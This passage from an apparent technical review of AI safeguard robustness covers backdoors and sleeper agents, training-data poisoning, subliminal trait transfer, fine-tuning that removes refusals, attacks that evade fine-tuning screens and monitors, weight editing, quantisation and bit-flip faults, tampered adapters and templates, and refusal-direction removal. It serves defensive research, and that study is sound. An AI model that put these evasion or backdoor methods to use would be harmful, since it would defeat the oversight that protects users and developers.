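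If developers cannot rely on ordinary training to remove a backdoor, they can try to detect it. The proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues do not rule this out, and detection has worked on several actual backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews some of this work. A scanner from Microsoft tries to extract memorised poisoned data from a model and rank possible triggers, and it needs no advance information about the trigger or the behaviour. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner is designed mainly for fixed triggers and may miss ones that vary with context.

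Other researchers have used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. On laboratory sleeper agents, the probes predicted almost perfectly when the model was about to misbehave. This result does not show that a probe would catch a backdoor built to evade it.

Detecting a backdoor does not necessarily reveal its exact trigger or how to disable it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent. Its method ranked phrases close in meaning to the trigger highest, but none of them set off the backdoor, so an investigator would still have to find the exact trigger. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied a harmless backdoor that switches languages. They found features in the activations that distinguished prompts with the trigger from others almost perfectly, but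 changing those features did not always change the behaviour.

The most promising backdoor removal method in *Compositional Threat Analysis* is a targeted form of latent adversarial training. The developer disturbs the model's activations to bring out bad behaviour, then trains the model against any that appears. In the models tested, this removed backdoors more effectively than ordinary methods, and the developer didn't need to know the trigger.

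### Poisoning outside the laboratory

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the data themselves. A real attacker has to get it through a web crawler and the developer's quality filters first. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would make it. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages in a large public web crawl. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters of an openly documented training dataset. Multiplying the three gives

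0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13% of pages. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in that dataset. To get 250 poisoned pages into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Not every route works. Text in online advertisements almost never reaches the training data, because the plain text that crawlers extract does not include it.

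The comparison with the 250-document result overstates the attacker's chances. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, roughly thirty times as long. The team also posted nothing on real sites, to avoid harm, and some sites may block automated posts in ways that aren't visible on their pages. However, an attacker who knows which filters a developer uses could write text that passes them more often.

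In the same paper, researchers trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on such comments, which favoured one company over a rival. When the comments made up 0.1% of training tokens, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. After instruction tuning (fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions) on clean data, that preference fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a model trained only on clean data. Less of the effect remained in larger models.

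For the agent backdoors, size had the opposite effect. This may be largely because a general preference affects many ordinary answers, which gives clean fine-tuning many chances to change it, while a backdoor affects only answers to a trigger that the clean data does not contain. The two attacks also differ in many other ways.

Laboratory experiments can measure what a given amount of poison does once it is in the data, but not whether anyone is trying to poison real training data or whether a particular commercial model already has a backdoor. People have long used comment spam and coordinated bot accounts to influence human readers, so the means of distributing poisoned text already exist. Finding out whether someone has used them to plant a backdoor would require examining actual training data and released models. Ordinary tests would not be enough, because they do not contain the trigger.

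The laboratory results support some defences. Graf and colleagues recommend that developers remove comments before training or filter them separately from the rest of the page. Hu and colleagues doubt that any data filter will catch enough poison, and think it is more important to check an agent's commands before they run. This check happens after the model has produced a command, so it does not depend on finding the poison.

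### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering can miss poison because training data can pass on a trait without any visible sign of it, as Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student often acquired the trait anyway. They called this effect subliminal learning. They also found it with broader misbehaviour and when the teacher wrote computer code.

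Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. In the most striking case, a student trained on number lists from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with about 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary lists. A simple classifier trained to tell lists by a teacher that favoured pandas from ordinary ones did hardly better than guessing. But the effect was uneven. Some students became less likely to name the intended animal, and one of the three models tested, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

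The size of this threat is uncertain. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect appeared when they trained an adapter but disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions in the prompt. One student model named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50.4% of answers when these instructions matched the ones used in training, but in only 12.9% when there were none, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. An attacker who does not know how the developer will train and deploy the model could hardly rely on the effect. However, adapters are a common way to fine-tune, so some risk remains.

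The original effect also mostly fails when teacher and student come from different model families. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) overcame this limit in *Phantom Transfer*. They had a teacher give short answers to everyday questions, with instructions to favour a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They then removed every visible reference to the target, but training on the cleaned data still passed the preference to students from other families, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

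The researchers then tried 11 defences that act on the data, and none stopped the attack consistently. In one, a language model checked the examples after reading a full description of the attack and its target. It caught every poisoned example in several older attacks, but at most 5.8% in this one. In the Reagan experiment, GPT-4.1 named Reagan as its favourite in 80% of answers when the researchers removed a random tenth of the data. It did so in 64% after the language model's check, and in 60% after another model had reworded every answer in the data.

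A filter that reads examples one at a time can find an instruction, a strange string or a dangerous recipe, but it will probably miss a preference that shows only as a slight tendency across thousands of harmless answers. However, most of these datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, not on their number, as in the backdoor experiments. A likely reason is that clean answers to similar questions counteract the preference, whereas clean data does not contain a backdoor's trigger. So someone who contributes a few examples is much less dangerous here than someone who supplies the whole dataset. Asking the trained models about their preferences also revealed the simple version of the attack, but this check worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

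### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Content filters are more likely to work against knowledge, because a model can usually learn a detailed fact only from text that contains it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing such text makes an open-weight model safer. They chose biology relevant to weapons and measured the model's knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless material.

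The filter had two stages. A program searched every document for words on a blocklist and let through those with fewer than two. This cleared more than 90% of documents with almost no computation. A small classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts, then classified the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. The strictest version left out the classifier and removed every document the blocklist had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining data.

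The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. When the test did not show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous subjects. Their general knowledge did not measurably suffer. Defences applied after training did about as well on this test, but they were weaker when the researchers attacked the weights. The filtered models withstood fine-tuning on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best defences applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the comparison defences but had no effect on the filtered models.

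These results are evidence that the defence covers fine-tuning, but only up to the amount of training tested. The attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and many attackers could run longer ones. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that good data would be harder to get than computing time. The test questions and papers used in the attack had cost over $200,000 to assemble. This argument seems reasonable for knowledge that few people have written down, but weaker for anything in ordinary textbooks.

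Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing knowledge in the prompt. The filtered models answered questions about a paper well when the prompt included its abstract. A model that can read and reason does not need to have memorised the material, so an agent with a search tool could make up for much of what the filter removed. Circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles the activations produced by harmful text, prevented the models from using the abstract. But no combination of defences stopped an attack that both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstract. Filtering's weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company can give trusted biologists access to the removed material through the prompt.

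Several papers from 2026 support the main finding, in different settings:

- *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The models became worse at viral proteins and no worse at others, and the gap grew with model size.
- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that medical knowledge was harder to restore after filtering than after unlearning. They then went further and, during pretraining, repeatedly adjusted the weights to make medical text less likely. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as after filtering alone.
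- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training. A developer could therefore put useful knowledge back later at a reasonable cost. The paper expects this to remain expensive for an attacker, but that depends on the attacker having less money or data than the developer.

Choosing what to remove is still difficult because researchers have not established which training texts lead to which abilities, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. *Deep Ignorance* also tried to teach filtered models falsehoods by adding invented biology documents to their training data. This did not help. The models often did better on the dangerous questions, perhaps because the documents made them more familiar with the subject.

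### Training safety in from the start

Developers can use pretraining data to change how a model behaves as well as what it knows. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built the SafeLM models this way. They filtered 600 billion tokens with a classifier and produced 100 billion tokens of new text by having harmful web pages rewritten with context that explains the harm. They also added educational texts about ethics, tags that mark harmful passages, and conversations in which a model refuses harmful requests. Together these measures reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%.

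This protection seems less durable than missing knowledge. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered SafeLM models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing several examples of bad behaviour also got past their training. Other researchers have attacked SafeLM without any training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what the filter is meant to prevent. A weapons protocol consists of precise facts that appear in few documents, whereas rudeness or a willingness to help with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model can pick it up from many sources or from a few examples in the prompt. Some exposure to harmful text may also help a model recognise what it should refuse. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far.

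SafeLM's protection also depends partly on how the operator runs the model. The tags are meant to work with a decoding procedure that steers away from passages the model would mark as harmful. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that the tags are much less effective without this procedure, and anyone who downloads the weights can use a different one.

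## Experiments on weights and adapters

Safety training changes how a model answers harmful requests but leaves most of its knowledge in the weights. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to pick a lock has usually been trained on plenty of text about locks. An attacker therefore only has to make the model answer, which is a much smaller change than teaching it something new.

As a simplified example, suppose a model opens its response by either refusing or complying, and refuses 98.2% of the time. Its score for refusing is then 4 higher than for complying, since e⁴/(1 + e⁴) ≈ 0.982. Fine-tuning that lowers this lead by 8 would make it comply 98.2% of the time. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations controls refusals, so a few fine-tuning examples may lower the lead for nearly all harmful requests at once. If the model calculated the lead separately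 for each kind of request, the attacker would need examples of every kind.

### Undoing refusal with ten examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table shows the percentage of answers that scored 5. The percentages before fine-tuning differ because the system prompts differed.

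| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 | 88.8 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 | 91.8 | 0.3 | 80.0 |
| 10 examples that teach obedience, with no harmful content | 0 | 87.3 | 0 | 72.1 |
| Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly, another ordinary dataset | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |

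Training on the ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20. For Llama-2, it took five weight updates. The fine-tuned models also complied with kinds of requests that were not in the examples, such as requests for malware. A policy brief on the study from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) concludes that fine-tuning mostly exposed behaviour that was already there.

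The last two rows of the table involve no attacker. Someone who only wants a model to follow instructions better can accidentally weaken its refusals, and so could a museum that fine-tunes a chatbot on the museum's past replies. Qi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the model forgets part of its safety training, or training it to be helpful works against training it to refuse. Larger and noisier updates generally did more damage. They also predicted that attackers would look for the harmless datasets that weaken refusals the most. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, a 2026 paper, pursues this idea.

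Both models in the 2023 study are now old, but the problem remains. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes.

### Fine-tuning services

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it unobserved. Customers of a fine-tuning service have less freedom, because the provider does the training and can check both the examples and the result. *Surgery* (2026), which proposes a defence for such services, points out that this arrangement also makes the provider fully responsible for safety.

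Screening works best on openly harmful data, but even there the results depend heavily on the screening tool. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 21 of the 100 harmful answers that Qi and colleagues used for training, while GPT-4 gave all 100 the highest harm score. Neither flagged any of the ten obedience examples.

A provider can also mix refusals into the customer's data. Adding 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%. This takes few resources and is plainly worth doing, but it did not restore the original level of safety in any of the tests. An attacker can also use refusals to hide the effect of harmful training. Qi and colleagues trained a model on harmful examples that contained a trigger and on refusals that did not. It gave harmful answers to 4.2% of plain requests and 63.3% of requests with the trigger, so a provider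 that tested only plain requests would have thought it nearly safe.

By 2025 some providers had stronger screening. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) attacked the most capable models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers fine-tune. OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock, which offered Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, screened the training data, but Google's Vertex AI did not. The researchers got past the screening by hiding a small share of harmful examples among thousands of harmless ones. They also attached a jailbreak to each harmful example, which trained the model to comply with requests containing that jailbreak, and then used the same jailbreak when testing the model.

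Each answer received a score from 0 (useless to an attacker) to 1. The most effective kind of jailbreak-tuning scored close to 1 on nearly every model, while several strong prompt-only jailbreaks stayed below 0.6. A fine-tuning job on a closed model cost about $50 on average. In tests on two small open-weight models, ten harmful examples among 5,000 could be enough to remove almost all refusals.

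Jailbreaks that worked better as prompts also tended to work better in fine-tuning. A defence against jailbreak prompts might therefore give some protection against fine-tuning, though Murphy and colleagues caution that they had few data points. Training GPT-4o on harmful examples alone produced a score of about 0.35, but adding an innocent request about writing style to each example raised it to 0.7 or more, and they cannot fully explain why.

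Jailbreak prompts often make a model's answers worse, but fine-tuning seems to do so less. Three of the four OpenAI models that the researchers checked kept their scores on a test of general knowledge. But the harm scores are weak evidence of whether the harmful answers were correct, so the study measured the models' willingness to help much better than the danger they posed.

Murphy and colleagues conclude that releasing any model that others can fine-tune also means releasing its "evil twin". This is slightly overstated for hosted models, because the provider can close an account and delete the fine-tuned model. Developers of open-weight models cannot do this, which also weakens the argument in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open-weight models is misguided because hosted models are vulnerable to fine-tuning too.

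#### Data that looks innocent

Better screening of individual examples cannot fully solve the problem. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) built attacks in which every training example and every later exchange with the model is ordinary and harmless. The harm comes from a pattern across the examples. A model can word the same answer in many ways, and fine-tuning can give those differences a meaning that only the attacker knows. A filter that judges one exchange at a time could stop these attacks only by blocking exchanges that honest customers have every day.

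The attacks got OpenAI's models to answer prohibited multiple-choice questions, evading both the company's safeguards and a stricter monitor that the researchers built. But picking one of four options conveys only two bits of information, and the attacker has to supply the options. The result is strong evidence that checking examples one by one has limits, but weaker evidence that anyone could extract long instructions this way.

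A provider can instead judge a fine-tuning job as a whole. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave this task to an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could read the customer's examples, question the original and fine-tuned models, and adapt a standard safety test to whatever it suspected. They ran it 20 times on each of eight kinds of attack and five honest jobs. At a threshold that produced false alarms in 1% of audits of honest jobs, the agent caught 56.2% of the attacks.

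The standard test alone caught 19.4%, because several of the attacked models misbehaved only when a request came in a particular form. For example, one gave harmful answers only in a cipher it had learned from the examples. The agent could work out the cipher from the data and then use it to question the model.

These percentages are imprecise. Each version of the auditor ran only 100 audits of honest jobs, so a 1% false-alarm rate means a single false alarm. With no false alarms allowed, the full version caught 6.2% of attacks, while one with fewer tools caught 45.3%. If 100 of 100,000 jobs were malicious, the auditor would flag about 56 of them and 999 honest jobs, so roughly 18 of every 19 alarms would be false. A provider could use the auditor to choose which jobs to examine more closely, but hardly to reject customers automatically. The eight attacks came from earlier papers, so the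 result does not measure how well the auditor catches attackers who know about it.

#### What providers changed

Some providers now check both the data and the finished model. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a guide for customers fine-tuning GPT-4o and similar models, describes a scan of the training data followed by simulated conversations with the fine-tuned model. A model that produces too much harmful content never becomes available, and customers cannot change how much is allowed. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists 13 categories in which OpenAI tests each finished model. It blocks any model that fails too often in one of them.

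Such tests should catch careless attacks and much accidental damage. But neither guide mentions searching for triggers, and the backdoored model that Qi and colleagues trained would have done well on requests without its trigger. The tests also cause trouble for honest customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that a dataset for planning data analysis failed the tests after passing them earlier with the same settings. According to a reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again.

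OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost it on 2 July. From 6 January 2027, even active customers will be unable to start new jobs, according to OpenAI's timeline. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI gives no reason in the timeline, so the closure should not be described as a safety measure, but it does remove one way for ordinary customers to change a model's weights.

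The software company Tessl reports that business customers can still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud services. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a fine-tuning service that was still open to outside developers in October.

### Changing a model without ordinary training

#### Editing a few weights

Researchers developed model editing to correct facts without retraining, for example when a museum appoints a new director. It relies on a part of each layer that works roughly like a lookup table. Trodet (2025), in *LLM Poisoning [1/3]*, an article from the security firm Synacktiv, explains that one matrix in this part detects what the text is about and a second adds related information to the activations. Changing the second matrix can change the information the model gives about one subject.

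Suppose the second matrix is W, the pattern that stands for the subject is k, and the editor wants the output v. The simplest edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

which gives W′k = v and changes nothing for inputs at right angles to k. If W is [[1, 0], [0, 1]], k is (0, 1) and v is (5, 1), the edit produces [[1, 5], [0, 1]]. The input (1, 0) still gives (1, 0), but (0, 1) now gives (5, 1). Practical methods add a correction based on typical text, so that the edit disturbs other inputs as little as possible.

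An attacker can use a trigger as the subject of an edit. *BadEdit*, a method from 2024, planted backdoors this way, usually with one fixed output. On safety-trained models, earlier editing methods could force an agreeable first word, but the model then tended to go back to refusing. In *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes*, Chen, Zhang and Pei (2025) addressed this by targeting a broad set of agreeable answers instead of a single word. They edited four open-weight chat models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, each in minutes and without a poisoned dataset. With the trigger, every model complied with more than 61% of harmful prompts, and the highest rate was 90.38%. Without it, most models stayed within 5 percentage points of their original rate.

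Checking the training data would not reveal such an edit, and a safety test without the trigger would probably miss it. Comparing the file's hash with the developer's would reveal it. Someone with both files could subtract one set of weights from the other and find a difference confined to one matrix. Neither comparison helps much if the uploader presents the file as a fine-tuned version, because honest fine-tuning also changes the hash and can change weights throughout the model.

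#### Faults that appear after compression

Many people run compressed models. Quantisation, the usual method, rounds each weight to save memory. If a program rounds to the nearest tenth, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so an attacker can move the original weight anywhere between 0.25 and 0.35 without affecting the compressed model.

In 2024, Egashira and colleagues used this freedom to make a model that changes its behaviour when a user compresses it. They trained a model to misbehave, calculated the range within which each weight would round to the same value, and then trained the misbehaviour away while keeping each weight within its range. The full-precision model behaved normally, but the compressed model wrote insecure code, inserted promotional content or refused harmless questions, depending on the experiment.

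Checking the signature does not detect this attack, because the file is exactly the one its publisher released. Tests of the full-precision model also miss it, so someone has to test the compressed version that people will run. Because compression methods round differently, a model that passes under one method may still fail under another.

#### Bits flipped in memory

A fault can also arise after the model has loaded. In a common 16-bit format, flipping a single bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. Attackers can sometimes flip bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, a technique called Rowhammer. Coalson and colleagues reported in 2024 that fewer than 25 well-chosen flips could make open-weight chat models comply with harmful requests.

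The attack changes the weights in memory but not the file on disk, so a hash check when the model loads does not detect it. Detecting the change requires checking the weights in memory repeatedly while the model runs. Error-correcting memory makes such attacks harder. The attacker also has to know the model's weights and run code on the same hardware, which rules out most people who might want to attack a chatbot.

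### Adapters and the other files that come with a model

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and works with lists of 4,096 activations. An adapter of width eight on two square matrices in each layer contains 65,536 numbers for each of the 64 matrices, or about 4.2 million in total. At two bytes per number, it takes up about 8 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model, so people can share it as easily as a photograph.

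An adapter can undo safety training just as other kinds of fine-tuning can. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish showed this in 2023 with Llama 2-Chat models of up to 70 billion parameters, using one graphics processor and spending less than $200. Others can then download the adapter instead of training their own. An adapter that adds a useful skill can also hide a backdoor. Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that an attacker could train a backdoor into one adapter and then combine it with adapters made for ordinary tasks, without further training.

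Safety tests of the base model are weak evidence of how such combinations behave. The tests measured the behaviour of W, but the user runs W + D, and D may have been made to change the tested behaviour. Even testing every adapter separately doesn't show what happens when users load several at once. In the model from the start of this section, the score for refusing is 4 higher than the score for complying. Suppose two adapters each lower this lead by 2.5 and the program always picks the likelier opening. The model still refuses with either adapter alone, because the lead is 1.5, but it complies with both, because the lead is −1. (In a real model the effects would not simply add up, because later layers are non-linear.) A site that hosts 1,000 adapters for one model would have to test 499,500 pairs, as well as groups of three or more.

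Some of the files that come with a model affect the prompt, such as the chat template, a small program that arranges the standing instructions and the user's messages in the format the model learned in training. It runs on every request, just before the text reaches the model. Someone who alters it can insert instructions that neither the user nor the company running the chatbot sees, and can make them appear only in certain conversations. In 2025, Pillar Security warned about altered templates in a popular file format that stores the template with the weights. Detecting such a change requires reading the template or recording the final text the model receives, because examining the weights would not reveal it.

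Other files threaten the computer that loads them. Trodet reports that researchers found models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, with hidden code that could give an attacker remote access as soon as someone loaded the file. The files used pickle, a storage format that can run code when opened.

Scanners can find known kinds of malicious code in such files, and formats that store only numbers remove most of this danger. Neither measure checks how the weights affect the model's behaviour, so neither can stop a backdoor in the weights. A digital signature proves who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. It protects against redistributors who tamper with someone else's model, if users check the signature and it covers the adapter and template as well as the weights. But a signed model can still contain a backdoor, because its publisher may be dishonest or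 may have unknowingly trained it on poisoned data.

### Training a model to resist tampering

None of these file checks stops people from tampering with their own copy of a model. The best-known attempt to make such tampering difficult is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024). TAR simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives them.

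Suppose a developer can choose between two versions of a model that both do no better than guessing on questions about biological weapons. After a short round of fine-tuning, one scores 60% and the other 30%. Ordinary safety training has no reason to prefer either version, because it considers the model only as it is now. TAR prefers the second. Its objective, slightly simplified, is to find weights W that minimise

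a · E[R(attack(W))] + b · K(W)

where attack(W) is the weights after a simulated attack and E is the average over many such attacks. R is low when the attacked model is still safe, K is low when the untouched model is still useful, and a and b set the balance between the two.

Training begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, the program runs several short attacks, each starting from the current weights, and measures R after each one. It then calculates how the attacked weights should change to lower R, and applies that change to the current weights instead. It uses this shortcut because calculating exactly how the current weights affect the outcome of an attack would take too much computation. The same update also lowers K, which measures the model's error in predicting harmless text and how far its activations have drifted from those of the starting model.

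The choice of R was crucial. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the attacked model for spreading its probability evenly over possible next tokens, which amounts to guessing. After enough rounds, this held back the simulated attacker throughout the attack. When they instead tried to make the attacker's training error as large as possible, the error rose sharply for the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly.

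Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, some lasting hundreds of steps and many unlike those used in training. TAR resisted them far better than 12 other safeguards, at a similar level of general knowledge. They limited their claim to attackers who fine-tune the model with modest compute, such as 500 steps, and did not consider jailbreak prompts.

#### The dispute over TAR's durability

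In a second 2024 paper, Qi and several new co-authors re-tested TAR and another defence and found both less durable than the original results had suggested. Small changes, such as a different random order of training examples, different fine-tuning settings or another way of asking the test questions, could recover much of what the safeguards were meant to block. An attacker can try several settings and keep whichever works, so an average over a fixed list of attacks can overstate protection considerably.

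Attackers may not need fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR and SEAM, a "self-destructing" defence meant to ruin a model when someone fine-tunes it for harm. The researchers either removed the refusal direction from the weights or wrote the start of the model's answer for it, which is called prefilling. These attacks succeeded between 16% and 96% of the time, depending on the model and the test. TAR was not designed to resist prefilling, but removing a direction changes the weights, so neither defence covers that point of attack. The same paper proposes including direction removal in safety training and reports that this makes both direction removal and fine-tuning less successful. As with TAR, an attacker can still look for a change that the training did not simulate.

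TAR may also do more damage to a model than its first tests showed. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) fine-tuned 11 models on dangerous material for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. At each test they multiplied a safety score (the error rate on biosecurity questions) by a capability score (accuracy on general questions), then averaged the products over the attack. A model that scores 0.9 on safety but 0.15 on capability gets only 0.135, less than the 0.32 of a model that scores 0.5 and 0.64.

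The TAR model came last, with an average safety of 0.917 but an average capability of just 0.144. Guessing on four-option questions would give 0.25, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers at all. This is a serious problem if honest users' fine-tuning has the same effect. If the collapse happens only when someone trains the model on dangerous material, however, a defender might welcome it, and SEAM aims for exactly this. The combined score does not separate the two cases. It also can't rank the other defences precisely. The best defended Llama model scored 0.321 and an undefended model of a slightly newer version scored 0.316, a difference that means little with only 100 questions per test.

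The pretraining filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood twenty times as many steps as TAR's example of a reasonable limit. Filtering therefore seems more promising than TAR for dangerous knowledge, but it does not help with refusals in general. Neither approach yet gives developers good reason to assume that safeguards will survive release.

### Fine-tuning for the worst case before release

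A developer can instead assume that the safeguards will fail and ask how dangerous the model would then be. OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing the weights of gpt-oss. Its researchers trained the model to stop refusing and made it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They trained it on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and on problems from security competitions.

They then compared the altered gpt-oss with other models. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold in both areas. It did slightly better in biology than existing open-weight models, but not by enough to advance the state of the art substantially. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

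This approach's main advantage over TAR is that it does not depend on the model's refusals lasting. Murphy and colleagues recommend something similar for every model that others can fine-tune, including hosted ones. They argue that a company should show before release that the model could not cause severe harm even if all its safeguards failed.

The result is still only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. OpenAI has more computing power and expertise than most attackers, so its attempt is a demanding test for 2025, but later attackers may have better methods, data and tools. The comparison with other open-weight models also allows total risk to keep growing, because each new release can pass while being slightly more dangerous than the models already available. A fixed limit on dangerous capability, such as the threshold OpenAI applied to o3, avoids this problem as long as the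 company does not raise it.

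## Experiments on activations and decoding

Someone who runs a model on their own computer can change its answers without training it or editing the weight file. They can alter the activations while the model processes a text, or change how the software chooses tokens.

### The refusal direction

Researchers find a direction in activation space by running a model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, averaging the activations for each set, and subtracting one average from the other. Suppose activations have two entries. Two harmful requests give (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2), and two harmless ones give (1, 1) and (1, 3), which average (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), which scaled to length 1 gives the direction r = (1, 0). Removing the component along r from (6, 3) leaves (0, 3), with no sign that the request was harmful. Adding (4, 0) to the harmless (1, 3) gives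 (5, 3), which later layers will probably treat as harmful.

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They calculated the difference between each model's average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at several token positions just before the answer begins. They then used separate instructions to choose the difference that controlled refusals best and changed other behaviour least.

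The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction at every layer and token largely stopped them from refusing. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

How often the altered models gave harmful answers depended partly on the standing instructions in the prompt. On a second set of 159 requests, the altered Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% with its default instructions and 79.9% without them. For Qwen 7B, the instructions made little difference (79.2% with them and 74.8% without). Someone who runs the model can leave the instructions out, so the figures without them are the better guide for open-weight models.

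The models lost little ability. After being altered, Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a test of general knowledge, down from 79.9%, and 90.8% on school mathematics, down from 91.2%. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell more consistently, perhaps because it covers topics close to those that models refuse to discuss, such as conspiracy theories. The method needs no examples of harmful answers, and altering a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in computing.

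Some jailbreak prompts may work through the same direction. In a small Qwen model, adding a string of odd-looking text to harmful requests made their activations along r resemble those of harmless requests. Attention also moved from the request to the string. Arditi and colleagues tested this with only one model and one string. They also caution that the direction may represent something like "danger" instead of refusal itself.

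#### Several directions, and newer models

Different kinds of refusal can correspond to different directions in a model's activations. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds in three models, including replies to incomplete questions and to requests that would require a body. The directions often had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests by similar amounts, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusal.

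Removing directions revealed a larger difference. Without the safety direction, models stopped refusing most harmful requests but still refused 30% to 50% of requests of the other kinds. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusals broadly, so having several refusal directions does not necessarily protect a model.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tests whether refusals are harder to remove from newer models, using five pairs of older and newer open-weight models. Abliteration is a common name for removing refusals by editing weights without ordinary training. After edits based on directions, the older OLMo model refused about 21% of 972 harmful prompts on average, and the newer one refused 58%. There was almost no difference between the two Mistral Small models.

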